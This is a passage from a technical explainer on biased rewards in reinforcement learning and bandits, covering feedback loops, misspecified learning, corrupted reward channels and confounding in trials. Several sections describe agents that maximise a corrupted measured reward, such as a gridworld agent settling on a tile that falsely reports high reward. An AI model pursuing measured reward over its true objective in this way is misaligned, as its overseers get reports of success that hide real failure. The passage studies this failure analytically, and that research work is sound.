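Selection adds to the bias only when the average error is not a straight-line function of v. If it is a straight-line function, as it is when the error and v are jointly normal, the ratio of covariance to variance is the same for every cut-off. The agent then ends up with the ordinary regression estimate, which is biased, but no more than it would be without selection.

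One constructed example has c = 1, a true coefficient of α = 15, and v spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average error is a cubic function of v. An ordinary regression on the full range of v gives 17, which is not far off. But if an agent chooses according to an estimate x, the data it collects lead in the long run to the estimate

f(x) = 17 − 80/x + 100/x²

This function has three fixed points, at 2, 5 and 10, and the true value of 15 is not among them.

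| Estimate that guides the choices | Long-run estimate from the resulting data |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 8.11 |
| 2 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 3.25 |
| 5 | 5.00 |
| 6 | 6.44 |
| 10 | 10.00 |
| 12 | 11.03 |

When an agent pools all its past data, its estimate moves gradually from the value in the left column towards the value in the right one. An estimate of 4 drifts down to 2, and an estimate of 6 drifts up to 10. An estimate could stay at 5 only if nothing moved it off that exact value. In 500 simulated runs of an agent that always took the action with the higher estimated reward, most estimates ended near 2 or 10. The environment was the same in every run, so the agent's final belief depended on chance results.

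An estimate of 2 can persist because the agent takes the risky action only when v is above 0.5. In that range, the average measured reward is 11.4 at the bottom and 13.8 at the top, with a dip in between, and the best-fitting line has a slope of 2. Rewards rise steeply at lower values of v, where the agent no longer takes the risky action.

These data confirm the slope but not the rest of the agent's belief. If the risky action's reward were 2v, its average above the cut-off would be 1.5, but the agent records about 11.1. The reward is supposed to be a line through the origin, and fitting such a line to the same data would give a slope of 14.3. So the agent gets stuck at a slope of 2 only because it fits a regression with a free intercept and then ignores the intercept when it chooses. The error is also extreme, with an average that ranges from −14.3 to 4.8, while the true reward of the risky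 action ranges from 0 to 15.

The example proves that several wrong beliefs can persist in one environment. A suitable error function can place any number of fixed points almost anywhere. This might help explain why similar companies keep different practices for years, but it doesn't show how often real measurement errors have the required shape.

### Why the loss keeps growing

Researchers usually judge bandit methods by their regret, which is the total reward an agent loses compared with one that knew the true rewards. As an agent's reward estimates converge to the truth, its mistakes become rarer and its regret grows much more slowly than the number of decisions. But an agent whose estimates converge to wrong values normally keeps making mistakes at a constant rate, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of decisions.

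In the example, an agent that believes α = 2 chooses wrongly whenever v is between 1/15 and 1/2, which happens 43% of the time. It loses 1.41 per decision on average, out of an attainable 7.53, so its total loss is about 14,000 after 10,000 decisions and 28,000 after 20,000.

An agent that believes α = 10 is also wrong forever, but only for 3% of decisions, where the two actions give nearly the same reward. It loses about 83 over 10,000 decisions. Both losses grow in proportion to time, although one is 169 times the other, so a company can't judge from the growth rate alone whether the problem is serious. With the ordinary regression estimate of 17, the loss would be about 5. In this example, almost all the loss comes from the selection rather than from the bias that started it.

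### Earlier versions of the idea

Airlines ran into a similar loop long before anyone described it in reinforcement learning. An airline that sells cheap and expensive tickets for the same flight has to choose a protection level, the number of seats it reserves for expensive tickets. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello, 2004) studies an airline that bases this choice on past sales of expensive tickets. Some customers would pay the high fare but buy a cheap ticket when one is available. If the airline releases more cheap seats, more of these customers buy them, and sales of expensive tickets fall. The airline takes this as low demand for expensive tickets and reserves fewer seats on the next flight, so even more customers buy cheap tickets.

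Their numerical example is a flight with 100 seats and fares of 1 and 0.7. The manager expects, on average, 75 customers who want only cheap tickets, followed by 75 who want only expensive ones. In fact there are 50 of each, and 50 flexible customers who arrive in between. The best protection level is 95 seats reserved for the expensive fare. The manager's wrong model gives 70, which is a tolerable mistake. But when the manager keeps updating the protection level from ticket sales, it falls to zero, the worst possible value, over 2,000 simulated flights. Revenue is then about 71 per flight, compared with roughly 96 at the best level.

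The manager would have done better to ignore the data. Kleywegt and colleagues use a good forecasting method throughout, but the manager treats demand for expensive tickets as fixed, when it depends on how many cheap tickets are on sale. The researchers note that some practitioners already knew of the effect and that Boyd and colleagues had reproduced it in simulations in 2001. In the journal version, Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006) attribute the spiral to incorrect assumptions about customer behaviour.

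Economists have a general theory of where such loops can end. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, consider people who learn with a model that cannot represent the truth. Their equilibrium combines actions and beliefs that satisfy two conditions:

- every action taken is the best one according to the beliefs;
- the beliefs contain only those versions of the model that best fit the data these actions generate.

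"Best fit" here means the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's predicted probabilities are from the actual ones. The first half of the name refers to the statistician Robert Berk, who showed in 1966 that Bayesian learning with a wrong model concentrates on the versions of the model closest to the truth in this sense. The equilibrium extends Berk's result, which applied to data unaffected by the learner's actions, to people whose actions change the data.

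The fixed point of the delivery platform satisfies both conditions if the platform assumes normally distributed noise of constant size, because least squares then gives the best fit. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) works through the closely related case of an overconfident worker. Suppose the worker's output is ability plus effort, multiplied by an unknown return, and effort a costs a²/2. Her true ability and the true return are both 1, so the best effort is 1, but she is certain that her ability is 2. At an effort of 1 she would expect to produce 3 if the return were 1. She produces 2 on average, so she concludes that the return is only 0.67. She reduces her effort to 0.67, and from her new output she infers a return of 0.625. Her effort and her estimate of the return both settle at 0.618. As with the platform, most of the error is already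 in the first estimate, and her response to it adds the rest.

The theory also covers loops that never settle. In another of their examples, a monopolist can charge 2 or 10, and the true average sales are 34 and 2, so the lower price brings in more revenue, 68 against 20. The monopolist assumes that demand is a straight line but considers only a range of lines that excludes the true one. If the monopolist charges 2 for a long time, the best-fitting line predicts revenue of 100 at a price of 10. If the monopolist charges 10 for a long time, the best-fitting lines predict more revenue at 2. Neither price can last, and in the only equilibrium the monopolist charges 10 one time in 36.

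Esponda and Pouzo prove that if a learner's actions converge to a single action, that action must be a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Caring about the future does not necessarily help. If the best-fitting versions of the model all agree about the results of the actions the learner takes, even a patient learner in a steady state expects to learn nothing from those actions, so the actions that are best for today's payoff are also best for a patient learner.

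Self-confirming equilibrium is an older concept in which people's beliefs are correct about everything they observe and can be wrong only about situations that never arise. They can make this mistake even when their model of the world allows for the truth. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, the model excludes the truth, so people can also misinterpret the data they observe.

### What reward bias adds

When the error is in the reward, the main difference is that the agent never observes its true reward. The airline and the worker have wrong models, but they observe the results they care about. The airline's revenue visibly falls as its protection level does, and somebody may eventually ask why. The delivery platform's measured reward rises while its true reward falls, and a more flexible model of the measured reward would not reveal this.

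Esponda and Pouzo (2021), in *Equilibrium in misspecified Markov decision processes*, had already extended the theory to decisions with delayed consequences. They defined an equilibrium for people who learn with a simplified view of how states follow one another. In the model of Li and colleagues, the mistake is in the reward, and their calculations for different values of c₂ show how state transitions can enlarge it.

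Li and colleagues also analyse the learning algorithms. Each policy update changes how the states evolve, so the data never come from one stable process while the agent is learning. They prove that, under certain conditions, the estimates from their corrected learning rules still converge.

Their results cover the feedback only for some methods. In their version of Q-learning, a fixed behaviour policy collects all the data, so the agent's estimates cannot affect what it observes next. Reward bias still distorts the values, but feedback does not amplify it. They study changing policies with actor-critic methods, in which the agent keeps an explicit policy and adjusts it as its value estimates change. Many practical versions of Q-learning also use the current estimates to choose actions, so they are exposed to the feedback but lack the same guarantee of convergence.

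## Why does ordinary exploration not remove the bias?

The delivery platform and the bank make mistakes partly because their own decisions limit what they observe. Trying other decisions corrects some errors. But the results of exploratory actions are measured in the same faulty way as all other results, so exploration alone can't show the agent where the measurement is wrong.

### Converging to the wrong target

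If the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, tabular Q-learning converges. With biased rewards, the estimates converge to the solution of

Q̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + b(s,a) + γ E[ max over a′ of Q̂(s′,a′) ]

The agent ends up with the best policy for the measured reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) likewise treats tabular Q-learning as a method that maximises observed reward in the long run, whatever the true reward is.

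Suppose a company can use one of two scripts for its customer chats. Script A satisfies 60% of customers, and the ratings are accurate. Script B satisfies only 40%, but it presses customers for good ratings, and 70% give them. The reward bias is 0 for A and 0.3 for B.

Epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 soon prefers B and then uses A for 5% of customers, or 50,000 in a million. An upper confidence bound rule with C = 1 uses A for only about 1,300 in a million. After 10,000 uses of B, Thompson sampling's distribution for B's success rate is centred near 0.7 with a standard deviation of about 0.005, so the true rate of 0.4 is about 65 standard deviations away. In all three cases the agent's uncertainty shrinks around r + b, because the methods treat every error as noise that more trials will average out.

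The upper confidence bound rule is normally the better exploration method, but here it does worse than epsilon-greedy. It satisfies barely more than 40% of customers, while epsilon-greedy satisfies about 41% and a coin toss would satisfy 50%. The rule spends little effort on actions with low measured rewards, and the truly best action is one of them.

Li and colleagues argue that exploration is supposed to give the agent knowledge about actions that look inferior, but if the measured rewards are biased, this knowledge is biased too. Everitt and colleagues point out that in ordinary reinforcement learning the agent learns the reward of a state only by being in that state, so no observation from elsewhere contradicts an inflated measurement there. An agent that finds an over-reported action therefore keeps returning to it. If an action is under-reported, each exploratory trial produces another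 low reward, which further discourages the agent from choosing it.

### The delivery platform explores

In the delivery model without exploration, incentives were an exact multiple of the number of users, A = θS, and the learned coefficient settled at 0.357 when the true one was 0.25. Li and colleagues do not add exploration to this example, but the extension is short. Let

A = θS + x

where x is random variation that is independent of S, symmetric around zero and has variance v. The platform again adds the known cost A²/2 to its measured reward and regresses the result on SA. The bias of this regression is Cov(SA, βA²)/Var(SA). Writing out the two terms gives

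SA = θS² + Sx

A² = θ²S² + 2θSx + x²

Because x is independent and symmetric, most of the cross terms average to zero, which leaves

Var(SA) = θ² Var(S²) + v E[S²]

Cov(SA, A²) = θ³ Var(S²) + 2θv E[S²]

The long-run estimate is therefore

θ⋆ + βθ · ( θ² Var(S²) + 2v E[S²] ) / ( θ² Var(S²) + v E[S²] )

Without exploration the fraction is 1, which gives the old result of θ⋆ + βθ. As v grows, the fraction rises towards 2, so exploration can nearly double the bias for a given θ. Under a fixed policy, the platform compares months with many users to months with few, and the inflation βA² is βθ for each unit of SA. With exploration, the platform also compares different incentives at the same number of users. Since the inflation grows with the square of A, a small increase in incentive adds inflation at twice the average rate, which is why the fraction rises towards 2.

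Now let S follow a standard normal distribution, so that it stands for the number of users relative to its usual level. Then E[S²] = 1 and Var(S²) = 2, and with θ⋆ = 0.25 and β = 0.3 the fixed point satisfies

θ = 0.25 + 0.3θ (2θ² + 2v)/(2θ² + v)

For v = 1 the solution is 0.5, because the fraction is then 2.5/1.5 and the right side is 0.25 + 0.15 × 5/3 = 0.5. The table gives other solutions, along with the true reward the platform would earn if it stopped exploring and used the learned coefficient. In the last column, the error is βS² instead of βA².

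| Variance of exploration, v | Learned coefficient, error βA² | True reward as a share of the best | Learned coefficient, error βS² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.357 | 82% | 0.687 |
| 0.01 | 0.363 | 80% | 0.684 |
| 0.1 | 0.398 | 65% | 0.658 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0% | 0.440 |
| 10 | 0.595 | −91% | 0.266 |
| Limit | 0.625 | −125% | 0.250 |

When incentives inflate the ratings, exploration makes the policy worse in every row. The limit of 0.625 is the coefficient that maximises the measured reward. The platform without exploration stopped well short of this limit only because its data varied too little for it to learn how much further it could raise the ratings.

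The lower rows of the table are unrealistic. The best incentives have a standard deviation of 0.25, and v = 1 means random variation four times as large, which would by itself reduce the platform's reward by sixteen times the best attainable reward. At v = 0.01, which is more plausible, the coefficient hardly changes, so moderate exploration increases this bias only slightly.

In the last column, by contrast, the error is βS², which doesn't depend on the incentives, so the measured and true rewards have the same best policy, A = 0.25S. Exploration moves the platform towards the best policy for the measured reward in both cases, and here that is also the best policy for the true reward.

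The platform could also use the variation from exploration to fit separate coefficients for SA and A². It would then learn the average measured reward exactly, as 0.25SA − 0.2A², and any amount of exploration would lead it to choose A = 0.625S. The fitted SA coefficient of 0.25 is correct, so if the platform were certain that side effects reduce the true reward by A²/2, it could infer that the missing 0.3A² is measurement error and choose A = 0.25S. But the measured rewards would be the same if side effects reduced the true reward by only 0.2A², so the platform would need information from outside the reward data to be certain.

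### Random choices in the two-armed bandit

Exploration helps more in the bandit example with a safe and a risky action. Li, Luo and Zhang's *Self-fulfilling Bandits* sets the true coefficient to 15. Agents that always take the action with the higher estimate mostly end up estimating it as 2 or 10, because they take the risky action only when the covariate v is above some cut-off.

If a coin toss picks the action instead, the agent sees the risky action's reward over the whole range of v. This removes the selection, but the regression settles at 17 rather than 15 because the covariate itself is correlated with the error. On the banner website, for example, older visitors would still arrive in cheerful periods.

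Nobody wants to choose at random forever, so practical methods mix random choices with deliberate ones and estimate from all the data together. Li and colleagues object that as long as the agent uses any data from its non-random choices, selection remains in the estimate. They do not calculate its size for epsilon-greedy, but their example allows it. With two actions, the risky one enters the data with probability 1 − ε/2 above the cut-off and ε/2 below it, and the estimate must again reproduce the cut-off that generated it. The stable results are approximately:

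| Share of random choices, ε | Where the estimate can settle |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 or 10 |
| 0.01 | 2.2 or 10.1 |
| 0.1 | 11.1 |
| 1 (always random) | 17 |

An agent with the low belief keeps it when one choice in a hundred is random. One in ten is enough to change it, because rewards at low values of v are so far below the fitted line that a few of them tilt it strongly. The estimate then settles at 11.1, which differs from both the true value and the estimate from random data, so the selection has again changed the result.

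Whether this is an improvement depends on where the agent would otherwise have ended. With ε = 0.1, it loses about 3,300 over 10,000 decisions, almost all of it from the random choices, compared with 14,000 for an agent stuck at 2 and 83 for one at 10. Exploration here protects the agent against getting stuck at 2. An agent could also experiment for a while, estimate from those data alone, and then act on the result of 17, which loses very little in this example. In another problem, the remaining regression bias could account for the larger part of the loss.

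Li and colleagues conclude that the solution is what they call causal exploration. In ordinary exploration, the site picks a banner at random after a visitor has arrived, when the visitor's age and mood are already set. Causal exploration needs earlier variation that shifts the covariate for reasons unrelated to the error. For instance, the site might advertise to older people in randomly chosen weeks. If these advertisements change who visits but have no other connection with clicks, they are an instrument for age, and the site can use the part of the variation in age that is unrelated to mood.

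Their simulations compare methods with similar exploration bonuses but different estimators. The true coefficients of the endogenous covariate are 4 for one action and 2 for the other. After 20,000 decisions, the upper confidence bound rule with ordinary regression overestimated them by 0.68 and 0.53 on average. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in none of 1,000 runs. With instruments, the average errors were below 0.01 and about 95% of the intervals contained the true value. These results suggest that exploration alone does not remove the bias, but they don't show how easily a company could find an instrument, because the simulated ones are valid by construction. Zhang and colleagues reach the same conclusion about standard linear bandit methods, which in their simulations also did worse than a version with instruments when covariates were endogenous.

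The contrast between the two kinds of exploration can be exaggerated. In their work on Markov decision processes, Li and colleagues apply it to companies that buy back their own shares. Ordinary exploration would mean trying buybacks of different sizes, which they consider insufficient when market mood distorts the stock returns used as the reward. But if mood distorts returns because companies also respond to it when deciding on buybacks, the problem is confounding, and choosing buyback sizes at random would help. Their objection is strongest where the action itself distorts the measurement, or where the error is correlated with the covariate.

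### Two worlds with the same rewards

Everitt and colleagues proved that no method of exploring can uncover the true reward unless the agent knows something about how the measurement can fail. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, gives a simple version of their argument. Exactly one of two buttons gives a point each round, and a scorekeeper announces the results. After four rounds the announcements reverse. Either the buttons have swapped or the scorekeeper has started to lie. Both explanations predict the same announcements for every sequence of presses, so no choice of buttons can show which one is true.

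The agent's data determine only the sum of the true reward r and the bias b. For any other true reward r′, the bias b′ = r + b − r′ would produce the same measured rewards.

The theorem turns this into a statement about losses. Suppose true rewards can take evenly spaced values between 0 and 1, and the agent can't rule out any true reward function or any way of distorting it. In one world, state s has the true reward r(s), and a distortion C_s turns it into the measured reward C_s(r(s)). (Everitt and colleagues attach rewards to states instead of actions, which makes little difference.) Now construct a mirror world with

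r⁻(s) = 1 − r(s) and C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x)

The measured reward in the mirror world is C_s(1 − (1 − r(s))), which equals C_s(r(s)), the measured reward in the original world. However the agent explores, it therefore has the same experiences with the same probabilities in both worlds and behaves the same way in both.

Let G be its expected total true reward over t steps in the first world. In the mirror world it gets t − G, because the two true rewards add up to 1 at every step. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could get in the first world. The highest total in the mirror world is then t − m. The agent's regrets are

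M − G in the first world, and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror world

The agent's regrets in the two worlds add up to M − m whatever it does, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. M − m is also the regret of the worst possible policy in the first world. If we choose the first world to make M − m as large as possible, we find that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

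For the two buttons, suppose the scorekeeper always announces that the left one pays. Over 100 presses the expected regrets are:

| Strategy | Regret if the scorekeeper is honest | Regret if the scorekeeper lies |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0 | 100 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 5 | 95 |
| Coin toss | 50 | 50 |

Exploration reduces the loss in one world only by increasing it in the other. The coin toss has the smallest worst-case loss because it ignores the announcements.

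Everitt and colleagues call their result unsurprising because the measured reward has no connection with the true one if every distortion is possible. This is a worst-case result, and few people would consider a completely reversed reward as likely as an accurate one. In practice, an agent would also have some beliefs about which errors are likely. This raises the question of whether such beliefs, together with exploration, are enough to remove the bias.

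### An agent that suspects its rewards

Everitt and colleagues examined this with a second theorem, whose assumptions make the problem much easier. The designers may guarantee that rewards are measured correctly in some states, and only a limited number of the other, "risky" states can have incorrect measurements. The agent can reach every state and stay there for any length of time. High true rewards are also common. For example, at least half of the risky states have a true reward of 0.5 or more.

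They then consider two idealised agents. One maximises the measured reward. The other is a Bayesian agent that knows the measurement may be wrong, assigns probabilities to the possible worlds, and treats the measured reward only as evidence about the true one. Both can suffer almost the largest possible regret. With n risky states, the average loss per step approaches 1 − 1/n in the worst case, even if the measurement can be wrong in only two states.

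The proof works by swapping the true rewards of two states. Suppose six risky states have measured rewards of 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 1. After visiting all of them, the Bayesian agent will prefer one state, and for most sensible beliefs this is the one with a measured reward of 1. But in another possible world with the same measured rewards, that state has a true reward of 1/6, and the state with a measured reward of 1/6 has a true reward of 1. The agent goes to the same state in that world and loses 5/6 per step forever.

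More visits don't help the agent decide between the two explanations, because both predict the observations equally well. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of two explanations by how much better one of them predicts the observations, so here the agent keeps the odds it started with. This argument applies only if the agent strictly prefers a single state once it has seen them all, which is true for almost all prior beliefs but not for some very uniform ones.

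If the Bayesian agent's prior beliefs are accurate, the bad worlds are rare and its average loss across worlds can still be small. But the theorem shows that exploration gives the agent no further information about which rewards are true, so it has to rely on those beliefs alone.

Random exploration can even favour the wrong states. In another of their examples, one action leads to a state whose reward is correctly observed as slightly less than 1, and all the others lead to a state with an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. With eleven actions, an epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 takes the good action less than 1% of the time. An agent acting completely at random would still go to the state with a true reward of 0 ten times out of eleven.

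### What happened in a gridworld

Everitt and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which an agent moves around a grid with one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9. One corrupt tile appears to give a reward of 1, but its true reward is 0. Empty tiles give 0.1, and walking into a wall gives 0. The agent can stay where it is, so its best policy is to find a goal tile and stay there.

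The experiments tested Q-learning with epsilon-greedy exploration at ε = 0.1 and with softmax exploration, which picks actions with higher estimated values more often. Each agent ran for a million steps, and the results are averages over 100 runs.

| Goal tiles | Agent | Measured reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Epsilon-greedy | 0.923 | 0.009 |
| 1 | Softmax | 0.671 | 0.035 |
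| 2 | Epsilon-greedy | 0.921 | 0.031 |
| 2 | Softmax | 0.671 | 0.074 |
| 4 | Epsilon-greedy | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| 4 | Softmax | 0.657 | 0.111 |

With one goal tile, the epsilon-greedy agent earned about a twelfth of the true reward it would have earned by standing still on an empty tile. Its average observed and true rewards are consistent with spending 91% of its time on the corrupt tile and nearly all the rest on empty tiles, where random moves took it. Exploration thus produced almost all of its true reward, but only by chance, and the agent then went straight back to the corrupt tile.

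Softmax got more true reward because it acted more randomly and so spent less time on the corrupt tile, but most of its results were below 0.1. Quantilising agents, which chose at random among the highly rated tiles, did better in every setting, although their results varied widely between runs.

The experiment illustrates the theory but gives little evidence of how common such failures are. The failure depended on the corrupt tile having a higher measured reward than the goal tiles. If its measured reward had been 0.8, the same agents would have had no reason to prefer it, and the bias would have done little harm.

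### What later work has added

Several later papers use pairs of worlds to work out how much knowledge about the errors an agent needs.

Errors may affect only a small share of the rewards. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) considers an adversary who replaces a fraction ε of them. The paper constructs two problems, each with a single state and a single action, whose measured rewards have the same distribution although their true values differ by order √ε. Some error is therefore unavoidable even in this case, but its lower limit shrinks as ε does. Cutting the corrupted share from 1% to 0.01% reduces this limit only by a factor of ten.

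*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) bears most directly on exploration. It considers a learner that can make only a limited number of queries for feedback, which is unreliable in some situations. For two possible worlds that differ only in those situations, the paper proves a lower limit on the learner's loss. The limit holds even if the learner chooses each query based on all earlier answers, so choosing queries adaptively doesn't remove it. The limit no longer applies if the learner can find out where the feedback is unreliable and direct its queries there.

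*STAR-GRPO* (2026) shows that even very large reward inflation can be undetectable from the observed rewards alone. It considers rewards that depend on how an answer is presented, so that the same answer could score lower in a standard form. For any distribution of observed rewards and any amount B, it constructs two models that produce that distribution, one in which every reward is sound and one in which every reward is too high by B. A detector that sees only these rewards raises the alarm equally often in both models, so it cannot be reliable in both.

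Assumptions about the true reward can also make it possible to distinguish true rewards from errors. In *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019) assume that the true reward changes smoothly between nearby states, while errors appear as sharp spikes. Their method flags states whose rewards differ too much from those of their neighbours and replaces those rewards with cautious estimates. In two small grids, an agent without this correction earned a true reward of 48 per episode, compared with 64 for the best policy. With the correction it reached 64, although it needed roughly twice as many episodes as an agent that saw the true rewards.

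The uncorrected agent learned by far the fastest. In one of the grids, it converged after about 5,400 episodes, compared with 31,400 for learning from the true rewards, because walking straight to an over-reported corner is an easy policy to learn. Fast, stable convergence therefore does not show that the rewards are right. The smoothness assumption would also not help the delivery platform, where reward inflation grows gradually with the incentives and never produces a spike.

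Nik Khah tested how an agent responds when it does get decisive information. The prompt gave a language model the true result of one round alongside the scorekeeper's announcement. Because a scorekeeper who starts lying in this game never stops, one such record is enough to tell whether the scorekeeper is lying. The largest model, with 72 billion parameters, always recognised a lying scorekeeper. But in games where nothing had changed, it accused an honest scorekeeper of lying 38% of the time. These were open models from 2024 that had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. They do show that an agent can have the missing information and still use it incorrectly.

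### What exploration does cure

Exploration is still the right way to correct errors caused by too little data, such as a greedy agent's low estimate of an action it abandoned too soon. It also helps when successive observations are strongly related, which makes estimates less precise. For this reason, Li and colleagues suggest exploring more when decisions have long-lasting effects.

Exploration can be worthwhile even when the measured rewards are biased. Suppose the true rewards of different actions and the biases in their measurement are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution. An agent that tries ten actions many times each and keeps the one with the highest measured reward gets a true reward of 1.09 on average. With a hundred actions, it gets 1.77, although the best of them would have given 2.51. In both cases, the agent overestimates its reward by a factor of two.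 The outcome would be worse if a few actions had extreme biases, since a wider search is more likely to find them.

Methods that do correct reward bias often need exploration as well. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent can learn the true rewards if it can observe each state's reward from enough other states, but only after it has visited those states. Li and colleagues propose bandit algorithms that use instrumental variables and begin with a period of purely random choices.

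## When does randomising the actions help?

Randomising the actions removes confounding, which is why medical researchers assign treatments at random to find out which ones work. In the examples so far, it did little against reward bias and sometimes made the learned policy worse. Most of those failures came from response error or an endogenous covariate, which randomising does not remove.

According to *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015), the statistician Ronald Fisher proposed randomising experiments to eliminate the influence of unobserved confounders. In a causal diagram, where arrows run from causes to effects, imposing the action deletes the arrow from the confounder to the action. *Best Arm Identification with Unknown Post-Action Context Distribution* (2026) relies on this step. Its method for finding the best of several actions needs no modification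 when there is an unobserved confounder, because the learner imposes every action it tries. But randomising does not remove any arrow from the action to the measurement error.

One can test a suspected bias by asking whether the measured reward would still be wrong on average if a lottery had picked the action. If not, the problem is confounding, and randomising can solve it. The riders' ratings would still be inflated, so randomising would not correct them.

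### A useful treatment that looks harmful

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severe cases and half are mild, and the database does not record which. Without treatment, 80% of mild cases and 30% of severe cases recover. Treatment raises both recovery rates by 10 percentage points. Doctors can see how ill each patient is, and they treat 80% of severe cases but only 20% of mild ones.

The treated group is therefore four-fifths severe, and its recovery rate is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.50. The untreated group is four-fifths mild, and its rate is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.70. In a randomised trial both groups would be half severe.

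| | Treated | Untreated | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Randomised trial | 0.65 | 0.55 | +0.10 |
| 90% records and 10% trial, pooled | 0.515 | 0.685 | −0.17 |

The last row shows that adding random data can fail to help. A learner that pools 90,000 hospital records with 10,000 randomised patients still concludes that the treatment does serious harm. It would need 180,000 randomised patients just to bring the pooled estimate of the treatment's effect up to zero. The 10,000 randomised patients alone would have given the right answer, with a standard error of about 0.01.

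Confounding can also make a treatment look better than it is. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl describe doctors who prescribe an expensive drug mainly to wealthier patients, who are better nourished and would have recovered anyway.

### A harmful treatment with the same records

In a variant of the example, treatment truly lowers the recovery rate by 0.05, but the hospital over-records recovery among treated patients by 0.15. Perhaps the treatment suppresses symptoms for a few weeks, and staff count those patients as recovered. A trial would show a recovery rate of 0.55 − 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.65 for treated patients and 0.55 for untreated ones, an apparent gain of 0.10.

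Every other figure in the table also stays the same. Treated severe cases still appear to recover 40% of the time and treated mild cases 90% of the time, so an analyst could not tell the harmful treatment from the useful one even if the database recorded severity.

In this version, the estimated effect is −0.20 from the hospital records and +0.10 from the trial, while the true effect is −0.05. Both estimates are off by 0.15, but only the trial leads to the wrong decision, because its estimate has the wrong sign. Confounding shifts the estimate from the records by −0.30, and response error shifts both estimates by +0.15. Randomising removes the confounding, which is the larger error, but leaves all of the response error that was partly offsetting it. A trial's result is therefore only as reliable as its outcome measure, though I would not take this as an argument for trusting confounded records,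 which get the sign right here by luck.

If the trial and the records cover the same kind of patients, comparing them measures the confounding. Here it is 0.15 in each group, in opposite directions. The comparison can't detect response error, because both sources contain it. Detecting that error requires a second, more reliable measurement of the outcome.

This happens in real trials. *A Model-Free and Finite-Population-Exact Framework for Randomized Experiments Subject to Outcome Misclassification* (Heng and Shaw, 2022) describes two ways a treatment can distort the record of its own effect. First, patients who know what they received may overstate their improvement, or hide their disappointment out of politeness towards the investigators. Blinding, which keeps patients and staff from knowing who received which treatment, prevents this where it is feasible. Second, the treatment may change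 how easily doctors can detect the disease, which blinding does not prevent.

Heng and Shaw's main example is a trial of finasteride, a drug intended to prevent prostate cancer. Over seven years, doctors diagnosed the cancer in 18.4% of the 4,368 men in the finasteride group and 24.4% of the 4,692 in the placebo group. But they diagnosed high-grade cancer, the more dangerous form, in 6.4% of the finasteride group and 5.1% of the placebo group. Both differences were statistically significant. Follow-up studies suggested that misclassification might explain the conflicting results, since a drug that changes the size of an organ can make a tumour in it easier or harder to find. Although the random assignment was sound, it could not establish whether finasteride caused dangerous tumours or helped doctors find them.

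The ASPIRE trial had a similar problem with its records, and its investigators had planned for a second measurement. The trial randomly assigned children's clinics to two ways of getting clinicians to deliver a firearm safety programme to parents. Both groups had a reminder in the electronic health record, and one also had practical support for the clinic. Clinicians recorded whether they had delivered the programme. Isenberg, Mitra and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating the average treatment effect in cluster-randomized trials with misclassified outcomes* that the assignment may affect what clinicians record as well as what they do.

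The investigators therefore also surveyed parents. Few replied, and those who had received the programme may have been more willing to. For each arm separately, Isenberg and colleagues use the replies to estimate how clinicians' records relate to parents' reports, and then correct all the records. This works only if, among parents with the same experience and recorded characteristics, the chance of replying does not depend on what the clinician wrote. That is plausible because parents did not see the clinicians' records.

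### Using the random part of the data

If confounding is the problem, the learner still has to separate the random choices from the rest. The simplest way is to analyse only the random choices. This requires a record of which choices were random, enough random choices for a precise estimate, and participants who resemble the people the policy will affect. The last condition often fails in medicine. Liao and colleagues note that trial populations can differ from the target patients in social, genetic and clinical characteristics.

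The obvious drawback is waste. An agent that explores 5% of the time would throw away 95% of its data. It can keep all of it by weighting each record by one divided by the probability of the action taken. Under the doctors' habits, a treated severe patient had a probability of 0.8 and gets a weight of 1.25. A treated mild patient had a probability of 0.2 and gets a weight of 5. The few mild patients who received treatment then stand in for the many who did not, and the weighted recovery rate among the treated is

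0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65

This matches the trial's answer without running a trial, but it requires knowing the doctors' treatment probabilities for severe and mild cases separately. An analyst who cannot see severity knows only that doctors treat half of all patients, so every record gets the same weight of 2 and the estimates stay at 0.50 and 0.70. Weighting by recorded probabilities fails if those probabilities omit the hidden factor, and the failure cannot be detected from the output.

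The analyst does not need to see the hidden factor if the true treatment probabilities were logged. Suppose a computer had assigned treatment at random, with probability 0.8 for severe cases and 0.2 for mild ones, and had logged the probability each time. The weights would be right even if someone later deleted the severity column. This is a good reason for automated systems to log the probability of every choice, which adds almost no overhead. Doctors do not record these probabilities, so analysts have to estimate them from whatever the database contains.

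Rawat points out that the logged probability of an action in reinforcement learning corresponds to what causal researchers call the propensity of a treatment, so the same conditions apply to both. The recorded outcome must be the one that followed from the actions taken. The recorded history must also account for whatever influenced both the choices and the outcomes, and in a sequential problem this must hold at every step. If a trial randomises the first treatment and doctors choose the later ones, it measures the effect of the first treatment followed by the doctors' usual care. Estimating a Q-value requires the effect of the first treatment followed by the best later actions, and the data on those later actions are still confounded.

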